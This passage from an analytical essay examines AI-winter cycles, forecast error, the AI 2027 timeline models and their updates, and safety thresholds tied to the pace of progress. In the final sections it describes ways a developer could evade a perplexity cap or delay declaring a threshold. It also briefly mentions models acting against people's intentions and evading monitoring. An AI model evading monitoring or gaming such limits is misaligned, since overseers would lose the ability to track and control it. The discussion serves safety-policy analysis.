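Slutsky's experiments are a reason for even more caution, because averaged noise is more regular than randomly timed events. When he took running totals of his running totals, the new series had waves of nearly equal length for about six cycles before the pattern broke up and another replaced it. He warned that in a much shorter series, such as ordinary economic statistics, people would be tempted to see the waves as strictly periodic.

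Even a real cycle would take a long time to measure. Slutsky cites 93 business cycles in 12 countries whose lengths had a standard deviation of 47% of their average. The cycles in his doubly summed lottery digits varied about as much, at 49%. If AI cycles also varied this much and averaged 14 years, an analyst would need about 22 of them, or three centuries of data, to estimate the average length with a standard error of 10%.

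### What a mechanism would have to predict

The record of AI winters is too short to show statistically whether they form a cycle, so the case for a cycle has to rest on what would cause one. People usually propose over-promising, funding delays and hardware limits, each of which has checkable consequences.

Over-promising is the most popular explanation for AI winters. According to a Medium article reproduced in Tea at Trianon's *From Medium* (2023), new techniques attract money and extravagant claims, the products turn out to make mundane errors, and a winter begins. If this is right, winters should come when the promised results are due. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that computers would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, and ARPA began its cuts in the early 1970s. The Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983, and DARPA abandoned the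 initiative's vehicle project in 1987. Both cases fit the explanation, but the delays were about ten years and four years, so they give no reason to expect winters at regular intervals.

The same theory can be applied to recent forecasts of human-level AI. Haigh reports in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025) that in 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman expected general-purpose, human-level AI within four or five years, and Elon Musk within one or two. If these forecasts are wrong, the theory predicts disappointment over Musk's by 2026 and over Altman's in 2028 or 2029. It predicts no winter if companies deliver what they promised.

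Over-promising alone cannot be enough to cause an AI winter. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas, led to impressive prototypes, won Turing Awards and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Database companies such as Oracle prospered as their products became the standard way to manage corporate data, while most buyers of expert system software struggled to build the skills to use it well. The outcomes differed because databases worked well enough in ordinary companies and expert systems did not, and the amount of early enthusiasm was a poor guide to which would.

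Funding delays would produce cycles like those in Yule's equation. Grants and investments should keep growing for a while after results disappoint, then keep falling after results improve. The delay should also differ between countries with different sponsors. South Korea's steady growth during the American slump is modest evidence for this, because a purely technical obstacle should have discouraged researchers everywhere.

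If hardware is the limit, a winter should end when computing gets cheap enough, whatever investors have been doing. IBM's overnight transcription in 1984 and the dictation programs of the late 1990s fit this pattern. So does AlexNet, which revived neural networks in 2012 with the help of graphics chips. But when that happens depends on the price of computing and how much of it the method needs, so this mechanism doesn't imply a fixed period either.

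The best forecast of a winter came from reasoning about causes like these. At a conference in 1984, at the height of the boom, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing failed because autonomous vehicles did not work, Japan's project made no progress, the start-ups collapsed and researchers renamed their projects. Much of this had started to happen by the end of the decade. McDermott had considered the scenario unlikely, and he based it on particular projects that could fail rather than on the number of years since the last winter.

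### The hype cycle

The consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle" describes new technologies in general. Each passes through an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. Despite its name, the sequence ends in steady use and doesn't repeat, so it predicts only one winter per technology.

AI as a whole has not followed the hype cycle. *Free exchange*, a column in *The Economist*, points out that AI has gone through hype and despair for decades without settling into the cycle's last stage. Expert systems and language models could be treated as separate technologies, each with its own curve. Even then, expert systems fit only loosely, because they never had a second rise under their own name. Database products absorbed their rules, and the companies that sold expert systems disappeared or changed hands.

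The column also checked the pattern against other technologies and found influential ones that did not follow it. Cloud computing grew in a more or less straight line, without euphoria or a bust, and solar power seems to be doing something similar. These examples show that a trough is not inevitable. To find out how common troughs are, researchers would have to choose a list of technologies in advance and follow all of them, including any that fail and are forgotten.

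"Expectations" also have no unit, so two observers can put the same technology at different points on the curve. In June 2024, a reader commenting on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, was already saying that winter was coming. In a 2026 paper, Senator placed generative AI just short of its peak. If observers can always move the peak to a later date, no evidence can disprove the curve.

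Senator proposes a simpler scheme with three possible endings for a boom. In disillusionment, funding disappears. In realism, expectations deflate slowly until people understand what the technology can do. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. This is a more honest description of what we can learn from history, since it leaves open which ending will occur.

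### Winters announced since 2018

Several indicators in recent years have looked like signs that a winter was starting. *Free exchange* notes that research interest in AI was declining as late as 2020. The AI Index (2024) counted about 88,000 AI publications in 2010 and more than 240,000 in 2022, but the number grew only 1.1% in 2022. Anyone who took that slowdown as a warning would have expected a downturn just as ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

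Conference attendance would have been no more reliable. According to AI Impacts, attendance at large AI conferences grew 3.76-fold between 2011 and 2019. Conferences then moved online during the pandemic, and Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* attributes a large spike at one of them, ICML, in 2021 to its virtual format. Any resulting drop in attendance when conferences returned to their ordinary format could look like a loss of interest.

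The Medium article that described the boom and bust appeared in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by more than 35 points. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, according to figures Senator cites. The article's warning was wrong as a forecast of a winter within three years, in either funding or technology.

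A common argument in 2024 was financial. Another reader of Marcus's newsletter contrasted $50 billion of investment in generative AI with $3 billion of revenue and concluded that investors were becoming more careful. Others in the same discussion expected a shake-out like the end of the dot-com boom, with weak companies failing and strong ones recovering. Todd calculates that revenue then grew several-fold a year. This growth weakens the financial argument somewhat, but costs have also grown quickly, so it doesn't show that the investments will pay off.

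It is therefore still unclear whether warnings of an investment bust are right. Senator cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and a figure that 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function. Neither number shows whether a bust is coming, because pilots of new technology often fail and wide use need not be profitable. Most of these warnings also lack a date and a threshold, so they cannot be proven false, unlike a forecast that investment will fall by half within three years and stay there for two.

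The earlier winters are a doubtful guide to what a bust would look like now. Haigh contrasts twentieth-century AI, which was mostly academic, relied on government money and was seldom used outside the laboratory, with today's AI, which is mostly commercial, relies on investors and runs on the platforms of large technology companies. No single agency could end this boom in the way DARPA helped to end earlier ones, but investors can change their minds much faster than government funders can.

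A loss of funding could also affect technical progress more directly than it did during the long slump, when researchers could do important work with little money. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students took a few months to match a speech recognition system that Microsoft had been developing for over a decade. A single leading training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Cheaper methods and existing hardware would soften the effect of a funding loss, but progress in frontier models would probably still slow, whereas progress in speech recognition and neural networks did not slow in the 1990s.

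## Forecasts and safety rules that extend the trends

The idea that AI winters recur in a cycle is of little use to forecasters, so most extend the rising trends instead. How wrong these forecasts could be depends on whether shocks fade or last. AI records are too short to tell us which is true, but we can calculate how large the error could be in each case.

### How quickly a forecast loses accuracy

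Farmer and Lafond work out the error for a random walk with drift. Suppose that y is the logarithm of a time horizon, that it rises by b a year on average, and that the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K. A forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, b̂, and adds τ years of it to the latest value. The error is then

τ(b − b̂) + e(t+1) + e(t+2) + … + e(t+τ)

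The first term comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ². The other terms are future shocks, which nobody can foresee and which add K² each. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up to

K²(τ + τ²/m)

With ten yearly changes and a forecast five years ahead, the term in brackets is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. The standard error is therefore √7.5, or about 2.7, times the standard deviation of a yearly shock.

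If the series scatters around a fixed line instead, the forecaster fits the line by least squares, and the variance is

σ²(1 + 1/n + (T − t̄)²/S)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of points, T is the date of the forecast, t̄ is the average date in the data, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from t̄. Ten changes require eleven points, at years 0 to 10, so t̄ is 5 and S is 110. For year 15, the sum in brackets is 1 + 0.09 + 0.91 = 2, and the standard error is about 1.4σ.

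| Years ahead | Random walk with drift (in units of K) | Fixed line (in units of σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

The two columns use different units, and converting them to the same unit widens the gap. If the data follow a fixed line, each yearly change contains the noise of two years, so the changes have a standard deviation of 1.4σ. A forecaster who mistook that series for a random walk would use 1.4σ as K and report a five-year standard error of 3.9σ, nearly three times too large. A forecaster who mistook a random walk for a fixed line would be overconfident, reporting a standard error that is too small.

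Forecasts from the two statistical models also start from different points. A random-walk forecast extends the trend from the newest AI model, however far that model lies above the line, while a fixed-line forecast extends the line itself.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on the costs of real technologies. They began with 66, including transistors and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they made forecasts from past years, estimating the drift from the previous five changes and predicting costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

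The errors grew with the forecasting distance much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond matched this by assuming that 63% of each year's shock is repeated the following year. That assumption raises the five-year standard error in the example above from 2.7 to about 3.6 shocks. They chose 63% to fit the errors, but direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 25%. Some of the extra error may therefore have another cause, such as changes in the drift.

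Their selection of technologies probably flatters the method. They used each full record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster halfway through the record could not have known. Even so, the longest forecasts tended to be slightly too optimistic about progress. (The bias was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.)

They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. A straight-line fit puts K at 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. METR's original doubling time of seven months is a rate of 1.19, so K would be about 1.3 doublings a year. A curved fit gives 0.8. Both calculations extrapolate beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, and apply a rule about costs to capabilities, so they only suggest a rough size for K.

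If K is one doubling, the 95% interval for a five-year forecast from ten changes is about 6 doublings either way, or three and a half years at METR's original pace. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected a much narrower range, late 2028 to early 2031, for the first AI with a time horizon of one working month (about 167 hours).

### What goes into a timeline model

METR's projection extends one trend line to one threshold. Timeline models go further by forecasting when AI will automate AI research, which requires assumptions about what time horizon would be enough and how much AI will speed up its own development before then. The best known is the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

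The main dispute about these models is whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. Suppose that the next doubling takes five months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months

Ten doublings take 33 months instead of 50, and twenty take 44 instead of 100. The total never exceeds 50 months, however many doublings the forecaster requires. The answer therefore depends largely on the assumption and much less on the required horizon.

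There is a reasonable argument for the assumption. An AI at least as reliable as people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon when measured against people, and steady doubling would never reach that. But this doesn't show that doubling times are already getting shorter, or by how much, and the curves fitted to METR's data could not settle those questions either.

One detailed critique of *AI 2027*'s timelines model recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters deny that they ever asked people to trust the model completely and argue that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a fair defence of modelling, but readers then need to know which parts of a forecast are intuition.

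The group's later updates make this fairly easy to check. In them, the group forecasts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table draws on Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

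| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Current time horizon | METR's latest estimates | Measurement |
| Present doubling time | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 (Lifland) | METR's data, adjusted by judgement |
| Whether doublings get shorter | Varies by forecaster | Judgement |
| 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder | 1 year (Kokotajlo) | Judgement |
| Speed-up of coding today | 2× (Kokotajlo) | Surveys and studies, weighed by judgement |
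| Speed-up at the Automated Coder | 20× (Kokotajlo) | An earlier model, adjusted by judgement |

In April, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive, and shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of new data. On a simple exponential starting from an 80% horizon of two hours, the faster doubling brings the date forward by about 17 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another 6.

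The last two rows use a method the group added in August because it considered the required horizon too uncertain. The method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's numbers, this must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The method removes one unknown but depends heavily on two others. In surveys of Anthropic employees, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters got 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers. The next table holds the 20× requirement fixed and varies the other two inputs.

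| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2× | 2 months | spring 2027 |
| 4× (the April survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04× (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | spring 2030 |

A third method uses revenue, and Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than it would be if the methods were independent, because all three extend quantities that have risen together for the same few years, and the same people chose the thresholds.

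Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, published a simpler timeline model in February 2026. It has eight parameters and predicts that AI will automate nearly all AI research and development in about 2032. A model this small relies on fewer judgements and is easier to check, but its forecast still depends on those judgements.

### How far the medians moved

AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In 2026 the median forecasts for the Automated Coder moved earlier.

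| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both medians moved about two years in seven months. Lifland's stated uncertainty easily covers a change of that size, since his 80% interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's ran only from January 2027 to April 2030.

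The next change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

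They reached this result partly by keeping only the simulated futures in which the speed-up is 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those futures is February 2027. But METR's interval for the overall acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, the AI-driven part could be from 1.2 to 2.4 times. Filtering on the central value discards that uncertainty. When a noisy measurement contradicts a model this sharply, the best estimate usually lies between them. The simpler extrapolations in the same update, which don't use the filter, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

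Another weakness is that the update treats the acceleration as a lasting increase in pace. If part of it was a one-time jump, as dprkay's redrawing of METR's chart suggests, the forecast extends a gain that has already ended. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made some modelling errors, but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

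### Too fast or too slow

By late November 2026, METR's update put the best models' time horizon at about 40 hours, or one working week. The table compares this and some earlier outcomes with what people had predicted or could have calculated from published trends.

| Extrapolation or prediction | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 8 hours in November 2026 | about 40 hours |
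| Four-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 hours in November 2026 | about 40 hours |
| Capability trend in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, converted to hours | about 40 hours in November 2026 | about 40 hours |
| Fast-progress scenario for 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* on OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |

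The four-month rate was already available in March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The third row uses the trend of 0.55 units a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and that paper's formula for converting capability (C) into minutes, e^(3.69C − 4.58). Its near-perfect agreement is partly luck, because the 40 hours is a rough figure.

The fourth row comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. A large expansion of reinforcement learning could have produced eight-hour horizons by August, but there was no very large jump. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 210 days historically.

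Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was, overall, about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. The figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With more data, they revised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%. Time horizons progressed at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the group's published curve, which contained an error.

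Forecasts that extended a simple line through the whole capability record have therefore been too slow, while the detailed scenario was too fast on most of its numbers. A single change of pace around 2024 explains most of the slow forecasts, so they count as roughly one miss and are weaker evidence of a general bias than they appear. Trend lines for training compute have missed in both directions. OpenAI's was far too fast, with a doubling time of 3.4 months, and Sevilla and colleagues' was too slow, at 9.9 months.

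These cases also don't show whether to fit a long record or a short one. The recent trend would have predicted time horizons better in 2025, but the recent trend in compute misled people in 2018. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used more years of data, which favours the long record when there is no good reason to think the pace has changed.

### A threshold on speed

Some safety rules depend on the same judgement about pace. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

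Including expected progress helps because a company that waits for proof may already have trained the models the rule was meant to cover. But it also makes the rule hard for outsiders to check, because expectations come from internal forecasts. Even a careful forecast can change a lot in three months, as the *AI 2027* group's did. A company could also use its discretion over forecasts to delay declaring that it had reached the threshold.

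A threshold on observed speed needs a baseline, and the choice can matter as much as the measurement. METR's faster trend for Anthropic is about 29 points a year, twice the previous pace of 15. Measured against the 8 points a year that Epoch AI found for the whole industry before April 2024, it would be more than three times as fast. (The two figures come from slightly different indexes, so the second ratio is rough.)

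### How soon an acceleration would show

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests how quickly outsiders could notice an acceleration. The researchers simulated models whose capability rises in a straight line and then bends upwards, along with benchmarks that get steadily harder. They generated scores, estimated the capabilities from those scores alone, and fitted two connected lines to the frontier without specifying where the bend was. They counted the acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

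With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The method's weakness is false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. These false alarms may also explain why the method detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations hardly any sooner than twofold ones. If many early detections are accidents, their timing should depend little on the true size of the change.

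The method can also miss a real change. On the historical data it found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That increase, a factor of 1.95, is just below the threshold of 2, so a strict rule would not have flagged it. Epoch AI adds that the simulation covers only a single sharp bend, and that detecting a gradual acceleration might need other methods.

The simulated capabilities also follow a fixed line with a bend. If shocks last instead, Farmer and Lafond's formula implies a longer wait to detect a change of pace. Suppose the frontier has been gaining 15 ECI points a year and the pace doubles. After s years, the frontier is 15s points above the forecast, and the forecast's standard error is K√(s + s²/m), where K measures the size of the shocks and m is the length of the record in years. Epoch AI's record up to late 2025 covers about four years, and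 its jumps imply a K of about 7 points. With those values, the gap takes 13 months to reach two standard errors. If we use only the record since GPT-4, K is about 4 points and the wait is four months.

### Acting before the evidence is significant

At the faster pace, the frontier would gain about 33 points during the thirteen months analysts waited, more than the 24 points that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5. Waiting for statistical significance protects against false alarms, but it does not account for the harm of missing an acceleration.

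Whether to act on an early signal depends on how likely it is to be right and on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that there was a 10% chance of an acceleration beforehand, that the method always detects a real one, and that it raises a false alarm 38% of the time. The probability that a given alarm is real is then

0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23%

Responding makes sense if ignoring a real acceleration would do more than 3.4 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. That standard is easy to meet for a small response, such as running more evaluations or letting auditors see internal data, but harder for a long pause in training, which would cost a company billions of dollars and might benefit a less careful competitor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likewise recommends using the method, along with other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for investigation.

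The case for responding also depends on how probable an acceleration was before the alarm. If other evidence had already put the probability at 50%, the same alarm would raise it to 72%, and even a fairly burdensome response could be worthwhile.

### A cap on perplexity

A limit on the level of capability does not require detecting a change of pace. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a minimum for one is also a minimum for the other. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904, for example, is a perplexity of about 2.5. Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures to track.

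The disputed trend still determines how soon such a limit would take effect. If the limit were 0.05 below the current loss, OpenAI would reach it in about four months at the steep rate METR fitted for 2026, or in about a year at the average rate over the whole record.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that a falling limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

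Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily worsen its model's measured loss without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new tokenizer or training objective was an evasion or an improvement.

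The third problem is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica similarly wants to track AI's share of the work of developing new models.

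Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, the ECI score at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best score (95% interval 35–75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace, from 14 ECI points a year to about 7. The companies in the data were also free to improve their pretraining. Under a cap, they would put that effort into other methods, so progress could be faster than the 52% figure implies, unless those methods ran into diminishing returns.

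Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. They think current pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman researcher, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits too. They also worry about an overhang, in which companies keep inventing better pretraining methods that the cap stops them from using in larger models, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. They think the delay would probably be worthwhile anyway, and they would add limits on research into pretraining algorithms.

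An overhang would also make the loss curve harder to interpret. Loss would fall steeply once developers lifted the cap, much as gw thinks OpenAI's did when the company cleared its backlog. Analysts could then mistake the fall for faster research.
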